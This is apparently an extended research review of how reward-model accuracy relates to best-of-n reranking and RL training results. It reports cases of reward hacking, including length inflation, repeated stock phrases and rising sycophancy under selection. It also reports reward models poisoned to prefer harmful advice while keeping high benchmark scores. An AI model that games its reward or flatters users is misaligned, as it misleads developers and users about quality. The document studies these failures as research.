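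Nobody has shown that Skywork Gemma 27B worked this way, but reward models do respond to which model wrote a response. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) left out combinations of large models when comparing responses from several models, because the reward models tended to favour one particular model. Length is another shortcut. In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, a baseline that favours longer responses agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieved. On pairs where users preferred the shorter response, the baseline was right 6% of the time.

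If one model writes all the responses being compared, a reward model can't gain anything by recognising which model wrote each one. This is the simplest safeguard, and Frick and colleagues used it for their pools of 32 responses.

*Personalized RewardBench* applies the same idea to personal taste. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, one with instructions to meet a particular user's stated wishes and one with instructions to avoid them. Human annotators rated how well each response met those wishes on a scale of 1 to 5. The preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The two were much closer in general quality, but not equal. On questions about society and culture, for example, the preferred responses averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A reward model with no information about the user can therefore still score somewhat better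 by favoring responses of higher general quality.

People can also write both responses. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which the preferred response is the title a researcher gave to an academic paper. They first had a language model write the rejected titles, but found that a simple classifier could pick these out by signs of machine writing. So they replaced them with real titles from similar papers by other researchers.

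### How much nine points can support

Frick and colleagues measured each accuracy on thousands of votes, so the accuracies are precise to about one percentage point. But the correlation is calculated from only nine data points, one per reward model. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 with nine points runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

*Rank correlation* makes the problem easier to see because it uses only the order of the items. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. The nine reward models in the table above form 36 pairs. Accuracy and Arena score agree on the order of 27 pairs and disagree on 8, with one tie, so tau is 0.53. Spearman's coefficient, the other common version, is the ordinary correlation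 between ranks.

Fifteen of the 27 agreements involve the two Athene models, which belong to one family and which some of the study's researchers helped develop. Among the other seven reward models, accuracy and Arena score agree on the order of 12 pairs and disagree on 8. The ordinary correlation between the accuracies and Arena scores in the table is 0.71, but falls to 0.28 without the Athene models. The experiment therefore supports choosing a reward model with clearly higher accuracy, but gives little reason to prefer one with 62% accuracy over one with 60%.

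Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine reward models. For human votes alone, they used seven measures in each of seven prompt categories. The highest of so many correlations will look stronger than it would on new reward models, because picking the highest favors measures that did well by chance. This applies to their finding that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicts later performance slightly better than its average accuracy does, with a correlation of up to 0.80.

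The correlation may also look too low because Frick and colleagues chose reward models that already scored well on RewardBench. Correlations shrink when the items compared vary little, an effect known as *restricted range*. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with policy quality across all reward models. In a group whose accuracies have half the usual spread, the same relationship produces a correlation of about 0.55, and with a quarter of the spread, about 0.32. RewardBench may therefore still help identify bad reward models even if it can't separate good ones. Restricted range alone wouldn't turn a positive correlation negative, but with only nine data points, chance easily could.

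Studies with more varied reward models or easier outcomes have found that better reward models tend to produce better later performance. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) compared a broad range of reward models on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF and found that better reward models led to better-aligned policies. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger best-of-n gains on programming and mathematics problems.

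*Personalized RewardBench* used an even smaller sample of six reward models. Their accuracy on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. The paper calls this a strong correlation and supports the rankings with narrow confidence intervals around each model's accuracy, but those intervals don't measure uncertainty about the correlation. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or higher about one time in four. Two older benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are also too few to establish that difference.

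### Reward models with errors planted in them

Real reward models are expensive to compare, so for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten of their own on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Any of the ten can serve as the gold reward model with the other nine as flawed proxies, which gives 90 gold-proxy pairs.

For each combination, Wen and colleagues measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench pairs, with the gold model deciding which response was better. They then optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the proxy and, separately, against the gold model. If $J$ is a policy's average gold score, the outcome is

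$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}.$$

Suppose the gold score starts at 1 and rises to 3 with the gold model but only to 2 with the proxy. The outcome is then 0.5, because the proxy produced half the gain that the gold model did.

Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. The coefficients aren't small, but proxies with nearly the same accuracy often had quite different outcomes. The conditions also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong, while commercial and academic reward models also differ in size, data and design. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they carry less information than 90 separate reward models would.

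Intuitively, a test should use responses from the policy the reward model will later train. Wen and colleagues checked this by rebuilding the test pairs with responses from one model at a time.

| Source of the test responses | Correlation with best-of-n outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench mixture | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B (the policy's starting model) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
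| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Accuracy on the policy's own responses predicted PPO performance best and best-of-n performance worst, but most of these differences are small relative to the variation of 0.03 to 0.05 between samples. Mixing responses from different authors did not visibly weaken the predictions, but this setup was unlikely to reveal the authorship problem. All ten reward models were trained on the same responses, so none was especially likely to rely on style.

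The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. The most useful pairs were a middling response paired with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response paired with a middling one for PPO. PPO pushes the policy further, so more of the reward model's comparisons during training are between responses that are already good.

The correlation also depended on the prompts. With best-of-n, results on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs but only 0.24 with accuracy on programming pairs. With PPO, the correlation was just 0.15 even for accuracy on mathematics pairs. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt affect one another during PPO training. Rewording the test prompts had little effect on how well accuracy predicted results with best-of-n, but it steadily weakened the prediction with PPO.

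The researchers suggest storing more than two responses per prompt. With five, the correlation between accuracy and outcome rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The gains were small, but the estimates also varied much less between samples of responses. For a fixed total number of responses, using more per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts. For a fixed number of human comparisons, using more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, although the benefit faded quickly when that number was small, and it had no significant benefit for PPO.

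### The same accuracy with different kinds of error

Why can two equally accurate reward models have such different results? Wen and colleagues start from the simplest case, where the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. They calculate the link between accuracy and overoptimization numerically, but it has an exact form. If $a$ is the proxy's accuracy on random pairs, the share of any proxy gain that is real is

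$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy. An accuracy of 75% means that half the gain is real, as in the earlier example where quality and error had equal variance. At 65%, near the top of Frick and colleagues' table, only 21% of the gain is real. At 90%, the share is 90%.

In the simulations, errors did not always behave this way. If they had, accuracy would have been all an evaluator needed, and more optimization would never have lowered true quality. As n increased, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy with one gold model but fell noticeably for nearly all proxies with another, even though some proxies in the two groups had similar accuracies.

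A reward model's accuracy measures how often it ranks pairs correctly, but the damage from its errors depends on which responses it misjudges. In the extreme case of the one-in-10,000 flaw described earlier, a selector that overrates only responses with that flaw still ranks about 99.98% of random pairs correctly, yet best-of-60,000 selection returns a flawed response almost every time.

Serious faults in real reward models can also leave a benchmark score nearly unchanged. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful preferences. Two of them, both built on Llama, then preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of held-out pairs. Their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points and stayed above that of an unmodified reward model built on Qwen, so a developer choosing by overall score would have picked either of them over the unmodified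 model.

### Steering a model one token at a time

A reward model can also influence a policy without training it. Rezk and colleagues studied *reward-guided decoding*, which suits personalization because training a separate policy for every user costs too much. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the text so far with each token added, and the system picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

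$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{<t}, v),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text already written and $w$ sets the strength of the steering. The reward model has to judge unfinished sentences, although its training and its accuracy test both use complete responses.

Rezk and colleagues first tested whether reward-model accuracy predicts *policy accuracy*, the share of stored pairs in which the combined score above favours the preferred response. On a dataset of summaries, Kendall's tau between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the language model. One method had 77% reward-model accuracy but only 50% to 55% policy accuracy, which was lower than the language model's accuracy without steering. Another method had 83% reward-model accuracy and 81% policy accuracy.

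Eight methods had both figures, which makes 28 pairs. A tau of 0.08 means accuracy ordered about 15 pairs correctly and 13 incorrectly, while 0.31 means about 18 and 10. If the two measures were unrelated, eight methods would produce a tau at least as far from zero as 0.31 about a quarter of the time. The results are also compatible with a fairly strong underlying relationship. On a second dataset, of conversations with people from many countries, tau was 0.17 to 0.29, again with few methods.

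Policy accuracy still involves only stored text. For the second step, Rezk and colleagues used their benchmark of paper titles, Pref-LaMP. Each system read an abstract and wrote a title in the author's style, and the score, ROUGE-1, measured how many words the title shared with the real one. The comparison doesn't involve a reward model. These are some of the results with a 7-billion-parameter language model:

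| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 45.5 |
| LoRE (personalized) | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| Standard reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Standard reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

Two reward models almost 20 points apart in accuracy led to equally good titles. Among the methods that used a reward model, the one with the highest policy accuracy produced much worse titles. Across all methods, no measure on stored pairs correlated positively with title quality at any model size.

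Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking and generation are completely decoupled. Restricted range could explain part of their result without complete decoupling. The best steered systems scored only half a point above no steering, so their outputs hardly differed in quality and there was almost no difference for accuracy to predict. The word-overlap score can register improvement, since showing the language model the user's earlier abstracts and titles raised it by more than three points, but it is crude because a good title may share few words with the author's. The firmest finding is that this kind of steering worked poorly here, even with accurate reward models.

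Grading each method with its own reward model would have hidden that. By that measure, the standard reward model's titles beat the unsteered ones 99.9% of the time. Titles from another method, GenARM, won 99.8% of the time, although they had slightly less word overlap than the unsteered titles.

### Harder stored tests

Some researchers have responded with fixed-response tests that are closer to how developers use reward models. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, RMB, covers 49 kinds of request and includes lists as well as pairs. Each list has one good response and at least two worse ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores the good response above all the others. This is much harder than judging pairs. If its errors were independent, a reward model that gets 80% of pairs right would pass only 51% of lists with three worse responses. Scores on the lists averaged 17.5% lower than on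 pairs and differed more between models.

Zhou and colleagues tested the lists' predictive value by having reward models choose the best of five new responses to prompts from outside benchmarks. The ranking from the lists generally matched these results better than the ranking from pairs, and RewardBench matched them poorly. But choosing from a list is almost the same task as choosing the best of five. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable, so the lists may not predict the results of training equally well. The test covered only reward models that output a score, and the benchmark's main table has eight of those. GPT-4 provided the quality ratings behind both the pairs and the lists, and it agreed with human annotators on 75% to 78% of sampled pairs.

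Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, make better use of a small grading budget by looking for disagreements. If two reward models both prefer the same response, a grader's verdict can't separate them. Luo and colleagues collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had ten reward models score them, with each model's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For reward models $A$ and $B$, they selected the ten pairs of responses with the largest value of

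$$\big|\,[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)]\,\big|.$$

The ten reward models form 45 pairings, so Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge only 450 pairs of responses. The resulting ranking of the reward models differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark of stored pairs.

The top reward model agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its disputed pairs and the bottom one on 24.9%. When two reward models disagree, Claude can agree with only one of them, so the ten agreement rates average 50% however good the models are. The rates cover only a few extreme cases, so a model with a low rate could still be right about most ordinary responses.

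The selection rule can also favour some reward models. Rescaling depends on a model's highest and lowest scores, so one extreme score pushes the rest of its scores close together. The largest differences will then come from pairs where the other model is most confident, which are the pairs that model is most likely to get right. Because different language models wrote the five responses to each prompt, a reward model could still benefit from recognising which one wrote a response.

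Skywork Gemma 27B came first in Luo and colleagues' ranking. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with that reward model tied with the one trained with InternLM2 20B and scored only a point above last place. The experiments used different prompts and judges, and the result for one reward model isn't enough to determine which ranking is better. Luo and colleagues compared their ranking with one from another set of stored pairs, but that comparison can't show which ranking better predicts how well a trained policy performs.

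## Studies that use one reward both to rerank and to train

The most direct evidence on whether reranking results transfer to training comes from studies that use the same reward both to rerank responses a policy has already written and to train a policy. If the results transferred, the rewards that are best for reranking would also produce the best policies when used for training.

### Best-of-16 and PPO with the same reward models

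In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran both tests with 17 reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them questions from real users that earlier benchmarks had not used. On most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

Both tests started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not on preference data. For best-of-16, it generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing test sets, which cover mathematics, programming, factual questions and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of their picks. Malik and colleagues also generated responses with stronger models, but more of those responses were correct,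 so the choice of reward model made less difference.

The other test was to train the same starting policy with PPO, once for each of the 17 reward models, and average each trained policy's scores on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1 before this training. The two tests used different sets of tasks, so the order of the reward models can be compared between them, but the scores cannot. Most of the tasks are graded with answer keys or programs, which leaves little room for evaluation leakage.

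The correlations below are calculated from the two scores the paper lists for every reward model. "Matched" means that the reward model was developed from the same line of models as the policy and trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO.

| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, matched | 9 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 | −0.11 |
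| Weak, matched | 3 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 0.97 |
| Unmatched | 5 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 | −0.90 |
| All | 17 | 20.8 to 56.4 | 38.0 to 60.7 | 0.85 |

The overall correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence for transfer than it appears, because it depends on the three weak reward models, which Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation is −0.54, so best-of-16 was no help in choosing among the rest. Two of the three were easy to identify from their best-of-16 scores of 20.8 and 39.7, but the third scored 49.8, higher than two reward models trained on correct labels.

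Among the nine strong matched models, the correlation is close to zero (−0.11, or 0.01 without the reward model that has the lowest best-of-16 score). This doesn't prove that the two uses are unrelated, because with nine points the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.72 to 0.60, and the PPO scores span only 1.2 points. Two of the nine reward models have the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, so they apparently differ only by chance. Yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two-thirds as large as the group's range. Each PPO score also comes from the best checkpoint across several training settings, which narrows the real differences and adds some luck.

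The narrow range is informative for a developer because a gap of almost six points in reranking disappeared after training. The policy trained with the reward model that had the lowest best-of-16 score, 48.0, ranked fourth of the nine.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues found earlier evidence of this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), where larger reward models helped best-of-n more than they helped PPO. Malik and colleagues cite that paper as showing that reward models with different benchmark accuracies can do similarly well in PPO.

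### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

The unmatched group is more worrying because the reward models that did better at best-of-16 trained worse policies, with the order of all five exactly reversed. If the two scores were unrelated, the chance of an exact reversal would be 1 in 120.

The group includes two kinds of mismatch. Two of its reward models share the policy's base model but were trained only on a different preference dataset, Skywork, and their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. The other three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They allow a cleaner comparison because other reward models in the study used the same data and settings with a different base model.

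| Base of the reward model | Preference data | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 53.6 and 53.0 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 56.4 and 55.7 | 54.5 and 55.8 |

Switching to the Llama base raised the best-of-16 score by 1.1 to 2.6 points but lowered the PPO score by 3.1 to 5.9. The drop in PPO score is much larger than the differences between repeated runs, and it persisted when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest best-of-16 score reached 56.4, but training with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. One of the reward models trained on reversed preferences did almost as well, at 54.2. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a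 high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of using the reward model itself.

Both bases descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so belonging to the same broad family was not enough. But the study tested only one unmatched base model, and the result remains unexplained. Reward models are slightly biased towards text from their own base model, which may help explain it. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each kind of reward model ranked its own base model's responses higher than the other kinds did. This bias has little effect on best-of-16, where one model writes all the candidates. PPO could gradually move the policy towards the favoured style, but nobody has shown that this happened.

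Matching the reward model to the policy may matter less in milder forms of training. When Frick and colleagues trained Llama policies with DPO, using InternLM2 7B as the reward model produced a better policy than using Skywork Llama 8B, even though InternLM2 is not from the Llama family.

### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why even a reward model with no ranking errors can train a policy poorly. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks correctly always selects the best response in the sample. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores, because it raises a response's probability according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average.

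Suppose a policy can give three responses to a question, and two reward models score them:

| Response | True quality | Starting probability | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.0 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 79% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Gibberish | 0.0 | 1% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

X ranks all three pairs correctly. Y ranks gibberish above the vague answer, so its accuracy is two-thirds. Best-of-2 raises the policy's average quality from 0.595 to 0.680 with X and to 0.672 with Y, so the more accurate model produces the larger improvement.

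Now train the policy instead. If each response has its own adjustable parameter $\theta_i$, and the policy's probabilities $\pi_i$ are proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, then one step of gradient ascent on the average score changes each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score and $\eta$ is the step size. With X, the average is 0.974, so a helpful answer scores only 0.026 above average and its probability barely moves. With Y, the average is 0.205 and a helpful answer scores 0.795 above it. After one step with $\eta = 5$, X has raised average quality from 0.595 to 0.596, while Y has raised it to 0.769.

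X does separate good text from bad, but it spends almost its whole range on gibberish that the policy hardly ever writes. What matters for training is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)],$$

which Razin and colleagues call *reward variance*. In the example it is 0.01 for X and 0.16 for Y. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, with other quantities held fixed. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. For policies with a separate parameter per response, as in the example, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than an almost completely inaccurate one.

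Longer training would not necessarily make up for X's disadvantage. Under the KL penalty in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs ($\beta = 0.05$), even the best policy for X gives the helpful answer only 27% of the time, while the best policy for Y gives it almost always. Rescaling the scores can help, though. GRPO divides them by their spread within each group of sampled responses, which would remove most of X's disadvantage here.

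Despite its errors, Y happened to give the best response the top score. A reward model with high variance that gave a worse response the top score would quickly train a bad policy.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and stored responses from other models. A sixth used ArmoRM's scores with the gaps between them reduced but their order unchanged. The researchers first put all the scores on a common scale.

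| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on stored responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised true reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised true reward more than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on stored responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

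These correlations rest on six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy partly reflects the study's design. Razin and colleagues say accuracy is not always negatively correlated with the gain. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall.

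Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. This dependence might explain the reversal in RewardBench 2 if the Llama-based reward models gave Tulu's responses nearly equal scores. Malik and colleagues did not report the variances, so low variance and a bias towards Llama-like text both remain possible explanations. An evaluator with a pool of responses from the policy under test can calculate reward variance from the scores the reward model has already given them.

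### A reward model that became less accurate and more useful

Selection and training sometimes improve together. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of small change to stored prompts and responses, such as typos, paraphrases or a different format for the final answer, none of which should affect which response is better. Yet on mathematics problems, changing the answer format alone cut one leading reward model's ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

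They then trained a *regularised* reward model, with a penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. On the original pairs, it was less accurate than a standard reward model in all four categories, for example 66.4% against 70.6% on difficult chat questions. On the altered pairs, it was more accurate in three of the four. In the fourth, safety, it lost less accuracy than the standard model but was still less accurate (73.1% against 75.3%).

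Wu and colleagues used both reward models for best-of-n selection, then fine-tuned a policy on each model's chosen responses. The regularised model led to better outputs, which won 59% of comparisons in the most favourable result. Reranking and training therefore ranked the two reward models the same way, and this ranking differed from the one based on accuracy on the original stored pairs. However, fine-tuning on chosen responses is an easy test of transfer, because the policy only imitates text that the reward model has already picked.

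### A reward learned from demonstrations

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used reinforcement learning. Their method, PARED, needs demonstrations but no preference pairs. The demonstrations were answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for either an adult or a child. A simple classifier learns to distinguish them from a policy's own answers using eight features, including length, topic and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration.

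The classifier scored a new demonstration above a policy's answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children, but it was much less effective at selecting answers. When it chose among 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, a judge preferred its choice to another candidate picked at random in 58.2% of decided comparisons (95% interval 54.4 to 61.9). For adults alone the figure was 54.1%, which chance could explain. Distinguishing GPT-5.1's answers from another model's is easier than choosing between 16 answers by the same model, and Wiliński and colleagues found that the 16 were often similar.

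Reinforcement learning gave larger gains on Qwen2.5-3B. These are win rates against the original model:

| Starting point | Before PARED | Reward fixed | Reward updated during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% by definition | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 79.0% | 58.1% | 85.8% |

Best-of-16 used a fixed reward, so the closer comparison is the column where training also used a fixed reward. In that column, the fine-tuned model got much worse. In the last column, reranking gave a modest gain and training a larger one, but the reward changed during training because the classifier kept learning to tell the policy's latest answers from the demonstrations. The last column is therefore limited evidence that a weak reranking result need not mean a weak reward.

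The reason was that the classifier had learned to treat longer answers as more likely to be demonstrations. With the reward fixed, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the classifier nearly always scored the policy's answers above the real demonstrations. When the classifier could keep updating, answers stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from its features also prevented the damage, and the win rate reached 83.7% even with a fixed reward.

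A reranking test would have been unlikely to reveal this fault, because selecting the longest of 16 answers can't make all of them two and a half times as long.

The two uses are also less comparable than they appear, because GPT-OSS-20B generated the candidates for reranking while Qwen was trained on the reward, and each needed its own classifier. With Gemma 3 4B, training from the original model gave a win rate of 51.7%, practically a tie.

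### Training effects that selection did not cause

When a policy improves after training on selected responses, the improvement may come from the selection or from the training itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) includes a control that separates these effects. The experiments started with models deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways. Each model wrote several responses per prompt, an outside reward model chose the best, and the model then trained on the chosen responses. In the control, the model trained without selection, on a single response per prompt written by always taking the most probable token.

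Each cell below covers 20 runs, five random seeds for each of four language models. The figures are the average change in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points, and the number of runs in which the rate fell.

| Behaviour | Reward model chose the responses | No selection |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −6.2 (13 runs) | −7.1 (14 runs) |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −0.5 (15 runs) | −0.8 (16 runs) |
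| Relying on a misleading cue in reviews | +1.7 (8 runs) | +1.2 (8 runs) |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +1.5 (2 runs) | −0.7 (6 runs) |

The first three rows are nearly the same with and without the reward model, so any improvement apparently came from training on self-written text. In the runs with selection, the improvement on exploiting flaws was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

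The last row, sycophancy, is different. It rose in 18 of 20 runs when the reward model selected the responses, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the average rise was small. Sycophancy did not rise on average in the control. This suggests that selection contributed to the rise, but the control also used a different sampling method, which could explain the difference.

Africa and Mani prove that if the chance that a response is misaligned rises with its score, best-of-n makes misaligned responses more common, and the effect grows with n. If the chance falls with the score, misaligned responses become rarer, and if it is the same at every score, selection does not change how common they are. For the other selection methods in their study, which relied on the model's own confidence, its ratings of itself or a small reranking model, the chance of misalignment was mostly the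 same at every score, but training on the selected responses changed behaviour. In such cases, a reranking study would correctly report that selection had no effect on misalignment, but would miss the change that training causes.

The rule makes it easy to check a selector on a stored pool if someone has labelled the misaligned responses. It can't predict what a model learns from text that all the candidates share. Most of the models trained to be sycophantic already had a high rate of sycophancy before that training, so even the best candidates would often have agreed with the user's mistake.

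### "User enjoys"

The clearest difference between reranking with a reward and training on it comes from a recommendation system. *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani, 2026) describes a system that explains to users why they might like a business. Two language models wrote 40 candidate explanations in advance for each user and business, and a small selector picked one. The grader was BERTScore, which compares word embeddings to measure how closely a text resembles a reference explanation.

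Choosing from the pool worked well by this measure. The best selector scored 0.500 on 2,958 test cases, compared with 0.444 for a simple rule without learning and 0.459 for an earlier system that writes a new explanation each time. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani also used BERTScore as the reward for training a 3-billion-parameter model to write explanations. Within hundreds of training steps, the model was repeating "user enjoys" five times in each output, because those words are common in the reference explanations.

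They argue that separating writing from selection prevents this failure by construction. That is true of the repeated phrase, since no selector can choose a phrase nobody wrote. But selecting from the pool still produced a milder version of the same problem. The lowest-scoring learned selector, at 0.458, returned a unique explanation 97.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the best selector, which raised its score partly by choosing the same stock explanations for different people.

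This study uses PPO in two different roles, which could mislead a reader of the title. The reinforcement learning methods that lost to pairwise ranking trained selectors to choose from the pool. The collapse happened in a separate experiment on a model that wrote its own text. The paper gives no scores or training details for that experiment.

### Strength of optimization, graders and models

| Study | Same policy in both tests | How the policy trained | Main grader |
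|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | yes | PPO with a KL penalty | mostly answer keys and programs |
| Wiliński and colleagues | no | GRPO with a KL penalty | a language model |
| Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani | no | reinforcement learning | the reward itself |

The amount of optimization explains much of the difference in how well selection and training agree. Best-of-16 sampling can make a response at most 16 times as likely, and a policy trained to imitate the winners has that same limited distribution as its target. Wu and colleagues trained their policy this way, and selection and training agreed most easily in their study. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A KL penalty slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, but Wiliński and colleagues used one and their policy's answers still became nearly three times as long.

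Strength can't explain the results in RewardBench 2, however, because all 17 reward models were used for PPO from the same starting policy, and the matched ones did well. The results differed because of how each reward model was related to the policy. Best-of-16 scores could not have shown this, since the unmatched reward models were good at choosing among the same policy's responses.

The studies that changed the language model between the two tests are harder to interpret. If a reward helps Qwen more than GPT-OSS-20B, it may be because Qwen, the smaller model, had more to gain. The win rates are also measured against different opponents. Wiliński and colleagues used another sample from the same pool in their reranking test and the original model in their training test.

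Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model that supplied the reward's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, Gemma 3 27B, are both Google models. If they share preferences, both gains are too high, and the larger one may be more inflated, because training can shift answers further toward a shared preference than choosing among 16 answers can. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani had no separate grader, but their generator's collapse was obvious from its output.
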